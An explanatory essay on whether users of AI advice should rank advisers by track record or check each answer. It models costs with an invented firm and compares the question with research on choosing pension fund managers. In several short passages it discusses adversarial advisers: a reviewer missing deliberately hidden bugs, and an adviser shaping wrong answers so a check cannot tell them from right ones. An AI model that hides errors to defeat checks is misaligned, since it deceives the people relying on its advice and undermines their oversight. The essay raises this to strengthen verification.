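# Choosing a trusted AI adviser or checking each piece of its advice

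## Two ways to limit the cost of bad advice

People and organisations ask AI systems for advice on contracts, tax returns, diagnoses, investments and computer code, and some of the answers are wrong. Users who regularly act on this advice can limit the damage by finding the system with the best record and relying on it, or by checking each answer before acting on it, whichever system it came from. Both methods take time and money and let some errors through.

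The problem is far older than AI. A patient can pick a surgeon by reputation or question the surgeon's plan, and a factory can pick a supplier or inspect each delivery. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, traces the question to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. AI changes the scale, because one firm may ask the same system a thousand questions a year. That is enough to estimate how often the system errs and to calculate which method saves more money.

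### Advisers, advice and high stakes

From here on, "adviser" means an AI system, in a given version and setup, that produces advice. The definition includes version and setup because changing either can change the error rate. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial document work, each in three setups. One task was to reconcile an account's closing balance with its transactions. Models got 83% of the items right when they simply did the task, 80% when they also had to cite sources and state their confidence, and 76% when they did all of this and then reread and corrected their work. Chance may explain these differences. Still, a record earned in one setup is evidence about that setup, and a user who rewrites the instructions or moves to a new version has a new adviser with a short record.

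Advice is any answer that someone may act on, such as a recommendation, a figure for a report, a draft clause or a piece of code. The arithmetic below treats each answer as either right or wrong, though real advice is often mostly right but wrong in a detail.

Advice is high-stakes when acting on an error in it would do harm that far outweighs the effort of checking it. AI companies identify such advice mostly by subject. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds users of its Claude models, lists eleven "High-risk Areas", among them law, medicine, personal finance, credit, housing and employment. In these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid users to automate high-stakes actions in a similar list of areas without human review, and define such actions by their material effect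 on a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. Neither company waives the review for a model with a good record. Anthropic does waive it, where the law allows, for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim. The direction of a possible error therefore matters as well as the subject, because wrongly refusing a claim may deprive a patient of an operation, whereas wrongly paying one loses the insurer some money.

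### Ranking, checking, and routing between them

Adviser ranking means ordering AI systems by their track records and relying on the best one. Nearly all the effort goes into gathering and comparing these records before the first question, and again when a new version appears. After that, the user uses each answer without checking it.

Answer checking means judging each answer before acting on it. A lawyer may read a contract clause, a program may recompute a figure, or another model may review code. Every answer needs a check, including the large majority that are correct. Many people check only some answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of people who use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), reports that 38% of participants said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never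 do.

Routing means choosing which of several models should answer each question. A router works question by question, as a checker does, but it decides before seeing any answer, so it still relies on the models' records. It can use each model's record on that kind of question, not just its overall average. One of Ahuja's four models, whose weights anyone can download, scored 93% over all the tasks together, close to the best model's 97%. On reconciliation it scored 32%, against 99% for the strongest model on that task. A router that sent reconciliations elsewhere would avoid the model's worst failures and could still use it for the other tasks.

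Investors face the same choice. A pension plan can hire a fund manager on past results and leave the trades to the manager, or it can have someone review every trade before it goes through. US pension law requires only periodic review of the manager. In 1975 guidance, the US Department of Labor told those who appoint trustees and other fiduciaries to review the appointees' performance "at reasonable intervals". A federal court in Pennsylvania applied the same standard in *Scalia v. WPN*, a case about a manager who had failed to diversify the investments of two plans. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Monitoring ERISA Investment Fiduciaries*, the court held that the committee which appointed the manager had no duty to review every decision, noted that at least one court had found quarterly monitoring sufficient, and ruled for the committee. The case also shows the weakness of periodic review,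 since the manager's breach came before the committee's monitoring could begin. A reviewer of every trade might have stopped the breach, but would also have delayed all the sound trades. Investors have decades of evidence on whether past results identify good managers.

### Judging the answer and judging its source

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025), an essay on whether people could rely on AI systems to do AI safety research, describes this contrast more generally. To find out whether an output has a certain property, such as accuracy, someone can examine the output itself (output-focused evaluation) or whatever produced it (process-focused evaluation). In Carlsmith's example, a reader evaluating a string theory textbook can work through its claims and try to understand them, or can look at the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it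 went through. Answer checking is output-focused, while adviser ranking and routing are process-focused.

Few people can follow string theory, so most readers of the textbook can judge it only by the professors' reputation. Goldman explains why laypeople are usually in this position. A novice who must choose between two experts can draw on five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who rate experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Only the arguments concern the advice itself, and Goldman thinks novices will find them hard to use. Much of an expert's case rests on "esoteric" statements, whose truth the novice cannot assess, and the novice will also struggle to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

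A novice can use the experts' arguments indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point and the rival never does, the novice can infer that the first expert probably knows more, even without being able to judge any of the rebuttals. Goldman calls this a delicate matter, because polish and quick replies can come from coaching. The warning applies even more to language models, which write fluent prose on subjects where they are wrong. A check by someone who knows little about the subject may therefore be weak, and the cost model below requires a number for how weak it is.

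Carlsmith's second example is a police investigator weighing an alibi. Bob tells a detailed, consistent story about the night of the murder, and the investigator concludes that he is probably telling the truth. That conclusion rests partly on the story and partly on the belief that Bob could not easily invent one so detailed and consistent. If Bob were a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, he could invent one, and the same story would be much weaker evidence. Carlsmith also describes a manager whose review of an employee's code may be good enough to catch innocent bugs but still miss bugs the employee has hidden on purpose. The review works as long as the manager also has reason to think the employee is not hiding any.

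What a check proves therefore depends on who produced the answer, and nobody can check an answer without some view of the adviser. Carlsmith notes that most real evaluation looks at both the output and the process that produced it, and that evidence about the process matters more when the check on the output is weaker.

### What a check costs and what it saves

Six quantities are enough for a first comparison:

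- p, the error rate: the share of the adviser's answers that are wrong
- C, the cost of an error that someone acts on
- k, the cost of one check
- s, the catch rate: the share of wrong answers that the check rejects
- f, the false alarm rate: the share of right answers that the check rejects
- r, the cost of replacing a rejected answer with a correct one

Without checks, the average cost of errors per question is p·C. With checks, the user pays k every time. A wrong answer still slips through on a share p·(1−s) of questions, and each of these costs C. The check also rejects some answers, a share (1−p)·f that were right and a share p·s that were wrong, and each rejection costs r. The average cost per question becomes

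k + p·(1−s)·C + r·[(1−p)·f + p·s].

Comparing this with p·C gives the condition under which checking pays:

p·s·C > k + r·[(1−p)·f + p·s].

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. The right side is the cost of the check plus the cost of dealing with what it rejects. If the check were perfect and replacements cost nothing, the condition would become p > k/C, meaning that checking would be worthwhile when the error rate exceeded the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error.

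Factories used a rule of this kind long before anyone applied it to AI. Papadakis (1985) worked through manufacturing examples of the statistician W. E. Deming's criterion, under which it is best to inspect either every item or none. If all answers have the same p and the same C, the condition above holds for all of them or for none, so checking only half makes no sense. Once some answers are riskier than others, checking only those can be better. Deming's criterion also assumes a stable process, with no batches from a period when production was out of control. For an AI adviser, a new version or an unfamiliar type of question can break the same assumption. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything, but in several of Papadakis's examples full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

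It is also possible to check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) put seven language models through scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on its work. In 32 of 74 scenarios, skipping the test was cheaper. In one of those 32, the test cost 0.30 in the exercise's units and cut the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it. One of the six saw the collaborator pass and then made sound choices, so the outcome looked fine and the waste was easy to overlook.

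The choice also depends on whose losses are counted. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to verify the result, while an employer bears a different share of the losses. They find that the worker switches abruptly between doing the task by hand, delegating with verification and delegating without it, so a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can change a worker's whole routine. In the terms used here, the worker bears k but only part of C, so skipping verification can be rational for the worker and still leave the employer worse off than before the AI arrived.

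### A firm with a thousand questions

Suppose a firm asks an AI adviser 1,000 high-stakes questions a year. Adviser A is wrong on 5% of them and adviser B on 4%. Each wrong answer the firm acts on costs $200,000. Checking an answer costs $500, and the check catches 70% of wrong answers but also rejects 10% of right ones. Replacing a rejected answer costs $1,000. These invented numbers are used throughout to compare the methods.

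| Method | Errors acted on | Cost of errors | Cost of checks | Cost of replacements | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50 | $10.0m | none | none | $10.0m |
| B alone | 40 | $8.0m | none | none | $8.0m |
| A with checks | 15 | $3.0m | $0.5m | $0.13m | $3.63m |
| B with checks | 12 | $2.4m | $0.5m | $0.12m | $3.02m |

Switching from A to the better adviser saves $2.0m a year, while keeping A and checking its answers saves $6.37m. Of A's 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and the check rejects 35 of those. It also rejects 95 of the 950 right answers, so nearly three in four rejections are false alarms. A manager who looked only at the rejected answers might well cancel the check, but it is worth keeping because a missed error costs $200,000 and a false alarm costs $1,000.

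With A's error rate, the check prevents a loss of 0.035·C per question and costs $630, including replacements, so it stops paying for itself when C falls below $18,000. The argument of Huang and colleagues applies here, because an employee who would lose, say, a $10,000 bonus over a mistake falls below that threshold, even though the firm is far above it. If C is $200,000 again, the check pays for itself until the adviser's error rate drops to about 0.43%.

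The case assumes that $1,000 buys a correct answer. If the firm could buy any number of these answers, it could replace all 1,000 for $1.0m and do without the adviser. The case therefore makes sense only if the source of replacements is scarce, for instance a senior specialist with time for a couple of hundred questions a year. Ahuja makes the related point that, in financial firms, an AI tool is worth paying for even at full review if checking costs much less than producing the answer, but not if checking costs nearly as much as deciding. The replacements may also be wrong. If the specialist erred as often as A, the 130 replacements would contain six or seven new errors, which would add $1.3m to the bill. Checked A would then cost $4.93m, still well below the $8.0m for B alone.

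The second assumption is that the reader catches a fixed share of errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, instead lets the chance of catching an error rise with checking time, with diminishing returns. Suppose a reader needs five minutes on average to find an error, repairing it takes ten minutes, and an error that gets out makes ten hours of work for someone else. If fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, the reader should not check at all. Above that rate, a reader who weighs these times correctly checks just long enough for 0.85% of drafts to go out with an error, so a better AI shortens the checking but does not reduce the number of errors that get out. This exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how fast people find errors. When the check is a set routine, such as a fixed battery of tests, a better adviser does mean fewer escaped errors, as with the fall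 from 15 to 12 in the table.

The point about Bob's alibi also applies to this case. After the check, 870 of A's answers pass and 15 of them are wrong, so an answer that has passed is still wrong 1.7% of the time. If an adviser errs on half its answers, 600 pass the same check and 150 of them are wrong, so a passed answer has a 25% chance of being wrong. If an adviser could shape its wrong answers so that the check rejected only 10% of them, the same share as of right answers, a pass would carry no information. A's passed answers would then be wrong 5% of the time, the same rate as without the check.

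### Comparing the shares of errors removed

A simple rule comes out of the case. Write pA and pB for the two advisers' error rates. Switching from A to B leaves errors that cost pB·C per question. Checking A leaves errors that cost pA·(1−s)·C. Apart from the cost of running the checks, checking wins when

s > (pA − pB)/pA.

The right-hand side is the share of A's errors that the switch would remove, so the better method is the one that removes the larger share. The comparison doesn't depend on how much harm an error does or on the number of questions. In the running example, the switch removes 20% of A's errors and the check removes 70%.

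The cost of checks somewhat raises the catch rate needed. The firm's yearly saving from checking A is $9.95m multiplied by the catch rate, s, less $595,000 for the checks and false alarms. To beat the $2.0m saved by moving to B, s has to exceed about 26%, compared with 20% under the simple rule. The gap narrows as errors get more expensive.

Using the rival without checks would cost less than checking A if the rival were wrong on fewer than about 1.8% of questions. At 1%, for example, switching would remove 80% of the errors and cost $2.0m a year, compared with $3.63m for A with checks. Accuracy scores make this hard to see, because 96% and 99% both look only slightly better than 95%, but moving from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of the errors and moving from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths. Lijo makes the same observation about checking time. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy looks very different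 on a leaderboard from going from 99% to 99.9%, yet each removes nine errors in ten. Each also saves a careful reader the same number of minutes, provided the stakes are high enough that checking is still worthwhile at 99.9%.

The rival with a 1% error rate is still worth checking, because checks would cut its yearly cost from $2.0m to about $1.2m. Before dropping the checks, the firm would need to know that the error rate was below 0.43%. By the method Lijo uses, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 700 audited answers with no errors.

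A mistaken belief about the adviser also weakens the checks. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer examined drafts by an AI writer, each with nine figures taken from company filings. When the reviewer had the writer's true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it that the writer erred one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the drafts. The reviewers were AI models with explicit costs, so the result provides little direct evidence about people. But it does show that the rule above is incomplete, because the rule treats s as a fixed property of the check, while an impressive ranking can lower the catch rate of whoever reads the adviser's answers afterwards.

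### When one error can be ruinous

All the totals so far are averages, so they don't distinguish a year with 50 errors of $200,000 from a year with one disaster of the same total cost. Suppose that 49 of A's 50 errors cost $100,000 each and one costs $5.1m. The average error still costs $200,000, and checked A still costs $3.63m a year on average. In seven years out of ten, the check catches the large error and the total is about $2.1m. In the other three, it misses the error and the total is about $7.2m. A firm that can lose only $5m would not survive one of those bad years, and its chance of getting through five years is about 17%. Adviser B with checks, the cheapest option in the table, raises that chance only to about 25%, assuming B avoids the large error one time in five, so the ranking of the four totals matters little to this firm.

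Ranking the advisers by number of errors can also put them in the wrong order. If two of B's 40 errors cost $5.1m each and the other 38 cost $100,000 each, B would cost $14.0m a year against A's $10.0m, despite making fewer errors. When costs vary this much, the two methods should be compared by the share of harm they remove, because a check that catches 70% of all errors may catch 90% of the low-cost ones and hardly any of the expensive ones.

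An adviser's record is a poor guide to such errors because the errors are rare. If an adviser gives a ruinous answer once in 10,000 questions, a record of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of containing none. The trading firm Knight Capital had a similarly hidden fault in the software that sent its orders to market. According to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), a code change in 2005 had left one function defective. Knight did not intend to use the function but left it in the software, and a botched update activated it on 1 August 2012. In 45 minutes the software sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight lost more than $460m. The software was not an AI adviser, but years of ordinary trading had not revealed the fault. Knight also lacked an adequate check at the last step, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the system with those that had come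 in. Before the market opened that day, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but nobody acted on them.

Some losses leave no chance to learn from them, but an average over many questions assumes that the user will still be there to ask the later ones. Carlsmith notes that if a flaw in AI-produced work spoils an attempt to make a model more capable, the training run fails and researchers try again, but there may be no second attempt if the flaw is in the argument that a powerful system is safe to run.

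People who work with AI advice already seem to treat bounded and unbounded losses differently. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group of software architects agreed that low-consequence proposals can go through without full understanding, while high-consequence ones need thorough verification. One architect would accept things not fully understood if the "blast radius" was more or less bounded. That condition suggests a remedy outside both methods, which is to cap C directly. Anthropic's policy applies a version of this to models that control machinery, where limits on speed, force, temperature or dose must be built into the equipment or a controller independent of the model's output. The SEC found that Knight's risk controls could not block orders that took the firm past its own capital thresholds. A working limit would have capped the loss even before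 anyone found the defective code.

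## What investors learned from ranking fund managers and their picks

Plan sponsors, the organisations that run pension plans, endowments and foundations, usually study past returns closely before they hire an outside firm to invest the money. Researchers can then track whether the chosen managers continued to perform well. Persistence means that managers who rank high in one period tend to rank high in the next. Ranking AI advisers also depends on persistence, because a user picks the adviser that gave the best answers last year and then acts on the answers it gives next year.

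### Hiring managers after good years

*The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examined decisions by 3,400 sponsors to hire and fire investment managers between 1994 and 2003. It compared the managers' returns before and after each decision with a benchmark, an index of the same kind of investment. Sponsors hired managers who had beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but that advantage disappeared after the hiring. LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* summarises a 2006 draft of the study that covered 8,204 hirings. Managers of domestic shares had beaten their benchmarks by a total of 12.0% over the three years before they were hired, and beat them by 0.7% over the three years after.

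A fired manager usually goes on investing for other clients, so the manager's later returns show what the sponsor would have earned by keeping the manager. The draft matched 660 firings with the hirings that followed and found that sponsors would have earned more, on average, by not switching. Institutional Investor's *The Futility of the Chase* reported that after three years the fired managers were 3.3 percentage points ahead of their benchmarks and the newly hired ones 1 point ahead. The published article concludes only that the returns would have been no different. Either way, the sponsors gained nothing from switching and had to pay for it. Wahal told AZ Big Media, in *Changing Investment Management Firms Costly*, that selling one portfolio and building another can cost up to 2%, which is $2m on a $100m account.

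Past returns were useful in some cases. In the draft that LeCompte describes, managers of international shares had beaten their benchmarks by 15.5% before they were hired and still beat them by 9.8% afterwards. Sponsors of large plans also did better than average, gaining 3.2% over the three years after a hiring.

These comparisons leave out the managers whom the sponsors could have hired but did not. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) includes them. It covers 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 US sponsors between 2002 and 2017, and compares the chosen managers with the other firms that offered the same kind of product in the same year, typically around a hundred. The chosen managers had outperformed the others by 3.71 percentage points over the three years before the decision, but trailed them by 0.93 points over the next three. Public pension plans, which made most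 of the decisions, accounted for the whole shortfall. At other sponsors, the chosen managers did about as well as the rest.

Sponsors also hired people they knew. The same study used a commercial database of career histories, board seats and other links to identify managers with a personal connection to someone at the sponsor. A connection raised a manager's chance of selection by 18%, and a strong connection raised it by 69%, while moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised it by 29%. The effect of connections was concentrated among small firms, where a shared reputation for quality is a less likely explanation. Connected managers did not earn higher returns after hiring or charge lower fees.

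### Paying someone else to do the ranking

Many sponsors leave the ranking to investment consultants, who interview managers and keep lists of those they recommend. *Picking winners* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) used annual surveys from 1999 to 2011 in which consultants named the managers of US shares they recommended. The consultants in the 2011 survey advised on about 90% of the money in the worldwide consulting market. Past returns had little influence on their choices. Moving from the bottom to the top of the performance ranking earned a fund half an extra recommendation, out of about 29 possible, while the same move on "soft" qualities, such as clear decision-making and a consistent philosophy, earned it six.

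Gaining the recommendation of a third of the consultants increased a fund's size by about 10%, or $0.8bn, within a year. But with every fund counted equally, recommended funds returned 7.13% a year, about one percentage point less than funds that no consultant recommended. When Jenkinson and colleagues weighted funds by size, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Size seems to explain the shortfall, because the average recommended fund managed $4bn, five times as much as the average unrecommended one, and large funds did worse. Even after allowing for size, recommended funds did not do measurably better than the others.

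Another draft of Goyal and Wahal's study seems to contradict this. In that draft, managers hired with a consultant's help returned 3.7% more over three years than those hired without one. But sponsors who used consultants may differ in other ways from those who did not, so comparing recommended with unrecommended funds comes closer to testing the ranking itself.

Investment consultants' marketing can overstate how well their recommended funds perform. In *Virtual Reality*, Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) obtained three large consultants' recommendations, and the calculations behind their marketing, from the UK financial regulator. The consultants claimed that their picks earned between 1.64% and 2.51% a year more than benchmarks, but the picks earned 0.20% a year less than similar funds that a client could have bought. The consultants had not invented their figures, but they compared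 their picks with an index, which the average institutional fund also beats before fees. Some also dropped funds that had left the recommended list early or included returns from before a fund had joined the database. Clients could not correct for this by discounting every claim equally, because the claimed results ranked in a different order from the actual ones.

Few sponsors would notice whether changing managers had helped, because the usual quarterly report shows returns only for a plan's current managers, not for those it has fired, according to Stewart (2022) in *Performance, Perception and Manager Selection*. Stewart surveyed 100 pension officers about their confidence in choosing managers. Their confidence rose with the attention they paid to past returns, but was unrelated to whether they thought it important to review results after hiring or firing a manager.

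### How often the top funds stay on top

Each year, S&P Dow Jones Indices counts how many US mutual funds keep their place in the rankings. It sells indices to providers of index funds, which compete with actively managed funds, so it has a commercial interest in showing that active managers disappoint. Its data come from a University of Chicago database that keeps funds after they close, so failed funds stay in the count. The table gives some of the results from *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, to the end of 2025. The last column shows what luck alone would produce if each period were independent of the one before.

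| Starting group | Test | Share that passed | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-company funds in the top half in 2021 | top half every year to 2025 | 4.5% | 6.25% |
| Large-company funds in the top half in 2023 | top half in 2024 and 2025 | 49% | 25% |
| Small-company funds in the top quarter for 2016–2020 | top quarter for 2021–2025 | 2.7% | 25% |
| High-yield bond funds in the top quarter for 2016–2020 | top quarter for 2021–2025 | 47% | 25% |

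S&P treats the first row as evidence of luck rather than skill. The count is 15 funds out of 334. Chance would give about 21, and a gap of six is well within ordinary variation. S&P also points out that no large-company fund stayed in the top quarter for all five years. But only 164 funds started there, and fewer than one would be expected to stay by chance.

Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2021, 59% were still there in 2022, but only 7% were there in both 2022 and 2023. If rankings were independent luck each year, half of the remaining group would have dropped out in 2023, but almost nine-tenths did. Funds with the same style, such as a preference for fast-growing companies, rise and fall together, so a change in the market can overturn the ranking in one year. When no such change comes, the same funds stay on top, which may be why 49% of the funds in the top half in 2023 stayed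 there through 2025. A sponsor who saw only those three years would have concluded that past performance predicts future performance. But a sponsor who fired the bottom quarter of large-company managers at the end of 2022 would have lost many of the next top performers. Of those funds, 49% were in the top quarter over the next three years, compared with 6% of the funds that had been in the top quarter.

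High-yield bond funds, which lend to companies with weak credit, are the main exception. Of the 38 top funds, 18 repeated, compared with the nine or ten expected by chance. If the funds' results were independent, luck would produce that many only about once in 400 times. But these funds hold similar bonds, so their results move together, and S&P reports on nine groups of funds, so one was likely to stand out. A fund could also stay near the top by consistently taking more risk, if riskier bonds did well in both periods.

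### Telling luck from skill

Styles also explain much of the persistence that earlier researchers found. *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) showed that last year's best funds tend to hold shares that have recently risen, and that such shares often keep rising for a while. After allowing for this and for fees, Carhart found hardly any persistence among good funds, though the worst funds kept underperforming. Since then, researchers have mostly measured skill by alpha, the average return that remains after subtracting what the market and common styles would have earned.

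Even alpha is a very noisy measure. Cochrane, in notes on this research, gives the standard rule: the part of an average return that luck can explain shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Suppose a manager's true skill is worth 2 percentage points a year, and that the yearly result varies around this average with a standard deviation of 5 points. After T years, the standard error of the average is 5/√T. For the true skill to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck, it must be that

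2 = 2 × 5/√T, so T = 25 years.

After 25 years, this manager has only an even chance of passing the test, because the measured average falls below the threshold half the time through bad luck. An 80% chance takes 49 years. If the results varied by only 3 points a year, an even chance would take 9 years and an 80% chance 18, which is still longer than most sponsors wait.

Researchers get around this by studying many funds at once, which lets them estimate how much skill there is in the whole group, though not which managers have it. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, ran 10,000 simulations of US funds between 1984 and 2006 in which returns behaved like the real ones, except that no fund had any skill. After costs, hardly any real funds did well enough to suggest that their managers could cover the fees. Before costs, there were more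 very good and very bad funds than luck would produce. The results are consistent with true skill averaging zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. About one manager in six would then add more than 1.25 points a year, and one in 43 more than 2.5 points.

This estimate helps to explain the fall from 12.0% to 0.7% in Goyal and Wahal's draft. A gain of 12% over three years is 4 points a year. With yearly noise of 5 points, the share of such a record that reflects skill is roughly

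1.25² / (1.25² + 5²/3) = 0.16.

The best guess about the manager's skill is therefore 0.16 × 4, or about 0.6 points a year, which adds up to about 2% over the next three years. This estimate is rough because the noise is an assumption and the estimate of skill comes from mutual funds, not pension accounts. Still, luck probably accounts for most of the record that got the manager hired, and the manager did not necessarily get worse afterward.

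*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimates how many apparently excellent funds are merely lucky. Suppose that out of 1,000 funds, 20 have enough skill to beat the market after fees, 750 have just enough to cover their fees (zero alpha) and 230 have too little. A standard test will pick out 18 of the 20 skilled funds, but also 5% of the 750, which is 37 or 38 funds. Two-thirds of the funds that appear skilled are therefore only lucky. Correcting for this requires only the share of all funds with zero alpha, which can be estimated from the spread of the test results. Among 2,076 US funds between 1975 and 2006, an estimated 75.4% had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha and only 0.6% had positive alpha. Before expenses, 9.6% of managers had positive alpha, so most of the skilled managers worked for funds whose charges used up the benefit.

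Other researchers think this method finds too little skill. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tested it on simulated funds and found that it classified 65% of those with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year as having zero alpha. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, argue that Fama and French's test can also miss funds with large true alphas, and that an earlier rival test finds skill where there is none. So skilled managers may be more common than the lowest estimates imply, but sponsors would still struggle to identify them because they face the same noise as researchers.

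### When money follows skill

In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Berk and Green proposed a reason why good records might fade even if the skill behind them is real. Suppose a manager can beat the benchmark by $10m a year, whatever the size of the fund, and charges a 1% fee. In a $200m fund, that is a gain of 5%, and clients keep 4%. These returns attract new clients, and once the fund reaches $1bn, the same $10m is a gain of only 1%. The fee takes all of it, so clients do no better than with an index fund. The manager is just as skilled and now earns $10m a year in fees, up from $2m. In such a market, past returns do not predict future ones, because clients have already acted on them.

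Some of the evidence fits. In a working paper with Jeffrey Busse, Goyal and Wahal studied 6,260 institutional portfolios between 1991 and 2004 and found that the winners among domestic share portfolios kept winning for up to a year. Investors then put a lot of money into them, and their alphas fell sharply the following year. Barras and colleagues looked at the funds that attracted the most new money and estimated that 18% had shown real skill in the five years before the inflow, compared with 2.4% in the five years after. Part of that drop may be luck running out, because investors reward lucky funds as readily as skilled ones.

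Fama and French report results that reject most of the theory's predictions about returns. If clients competed away every advantage and no more, funds should match their benchmarks after costs, but the average fund fell short by almost 1% a year. Goyal and colleagues doubt that growth explains the poor results of newly hired managers, since the typical new account added only 0.1% to what the firm already managed. They also cite research that found no harm from size in individual funds, contrary to Jenkinson and colleagues' findings. Inflows probably erode some good records, but luck may explain more of their decline.

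Recent machine-learning studies offer more hope of picking good funds. In *Machine Learning and Fund Characteristics Help to Select Mutual Funds with Positive Alpha*, DeMiguel, Gil-Bazo and colleagues (2023) trained models on past returns, fees, flows and other fund features, and tested them on later years. The funds the models selected earned an alpha of 2.4% a year after all costs. Past performance predicted best for funds that departed furthest from their benchmarks, which a simple ranking of all funds would miss. In *Machine-Learning the Skill of Mutual Fund Managers*, Kaniel, Lin and colleagues (2023) separated good from bad funds for more than three years ahead, mainly using recent returns and flows.

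These results weaken the claim that nobody can choose funds well, but both studies picked among past funds using methods that no investor had at the time. Researchers also try many variables and publish those that work. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) checked 97 published ways of predicting share returns. Profits were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. If many investors adopted the fund-picking models, their money would flow to the same funds, and Berk and Green's argument would apply to those funds.

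### Judging picks instead of managers

An investor could also ignore the managers' overall records and look for their best individual picks. *Best Ideas* (Antón, Cohen and Polk, 2021) examined the share each manager had bet on most heavily relative to a benchmark. These shares beat the market, and the managers' other holdings, by about 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points a year, depending on the benchmark. Most of the other holdings showed no significant advantage. A fund with an ordinary record may contain a few very good decisions among many mediocre ones, perhaps because managers need to spread a large sum over many shares and want to avoid embarrassing swings in returns.

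In *Forecasting Stock Returns through an Efficient Aggregation of Mutual Fund Holdings*, Wermers, Yao and Zhao (2012) scored each share by the records of the funds that held it. A share scored well if successful funds owned a lot of it and unsuccessful ones avoided it. The scores predicted returns, even after allowing for well-known signals such as recent price rises. One fund's record is mostly noise, but hundreds of funds may hold the same share, and combining their records partly cancels out the noise.

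A manager can also be good at one kind of decision and bad at another. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2023) studied 4.4 million trades in 783 large portfolios. The shares that professional managers bought did better than randomly chosen alternatives, but the managers would have done better selling other holdings at random. They sold better on days when the company announced its earnings and they had reason to look at it closely, which suggests that they normally give selling too little thought. The overall return combines both skills, so a client who sees nothing else can't tell that the manager needs help with selling.

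An investor trying to identify the good picks in advance could use the size of a fund's bets, which, unlike most signs of skill, is visible before the outcome. But funds publish their holdings weeks late, and a position may be large only because the share price has risen since the purchase. The advantage of the largest bets is also small compared with the random variation in returns. If a share's yearly return varies around the market's with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an advantage of 4 points raises its chance of beating the market from 50% to about 55%. Someone who buys hundreds of these favourites may profit from that, but it is weak evidence that any particular pick is right.

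These methods are also weaker than answer checking in the sense used here, because the researchers didn't examine managers' reasons for buying a share. They relied on the manager's own confidence, agreement with other managers or the type of decision. Checking a pick properly would mean repeating the analysis, and an investor who could do that reliably would have little need for the manager.

### How far the comparison with AI advisers holds

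Most of what erodes a fund's advantage doesn't apply to an AI adviser. A model that answers a tax question correctly for one firm can do the same for ten thousand others. Fama and French stress that active investing is a zero-sum game before costs, because one investor's gain over the market is another's loss. Advice on contracts or computer code has no such limit, and every adviser could be right 99% of the time. The exception is advice whose value depends on others not having it, such as stock tips or a bid in an auction. If thousands of traders follow the same model's picks, prices will move until the picks are no longer worth following.

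AI models are also much easier to test than fund managers. A fund produces only one annual result a year, and nobody can rerun 2022 to see whether the manager was lucky. A firm can give two models the same thousand questions in a day and a new set the next, although telling a 4% error rate from a 5% one takes several thousand questions.

The firm in the running case expects to save $2.0m a year by switching from adviser A to adviser B. If the records of AI advisers were as noisy as three years of fund returns, only 16% of the gap between A and B would probably last, and the switch would save about $0.3m. If the firm instead measured the gap with a large test on its own kind of question, most of the $2.0m should be real. The $6.37m that the firm saves by checking A's answers does not depend on the comparison with B.

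Funds are easier to judge than AI advisers in two respects. Everyone can see at the end of the year what a fund has earned, but an error in a contract may stay hidden until a dispute arises years later, so the reliability of a record of AI advice depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for mistakes. Sponsors can also watch the same manager for a decade, whereas a new version of a model may replace the old one within months.

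Investors' mistakes in choosing fund managers apply to AI advisers more readily than the behaviour of the funds does. An AI vendor can choose a flattering comparison or leave out unfavourable cases, as the consultants did, and a firm can prefer a vendor it already knows. The firm can also stop tracking an adviser once it has dropped it. Stewart recommends that pension plans keep tracking the managers they have fired and judge their own decisions by those returns. A firm can do the same by sending its old model a sample of each month's questions, which costs very little and shows whether switching was worthwhile.

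The evidence on single picks is less relevant to checking an AI system's answers, because a pick's quality depends on future prices that no one can look up. Much of what people ask AI systems can be checked right away. For example, a reader can compare a quoted statute with the published text. But a model's forecast of next year's interest rates is about as hard to check as a stock pick, and a firm that relies on such forecasts has little to go on except the forecaster's record.

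## Testing AI models before trusting one of them

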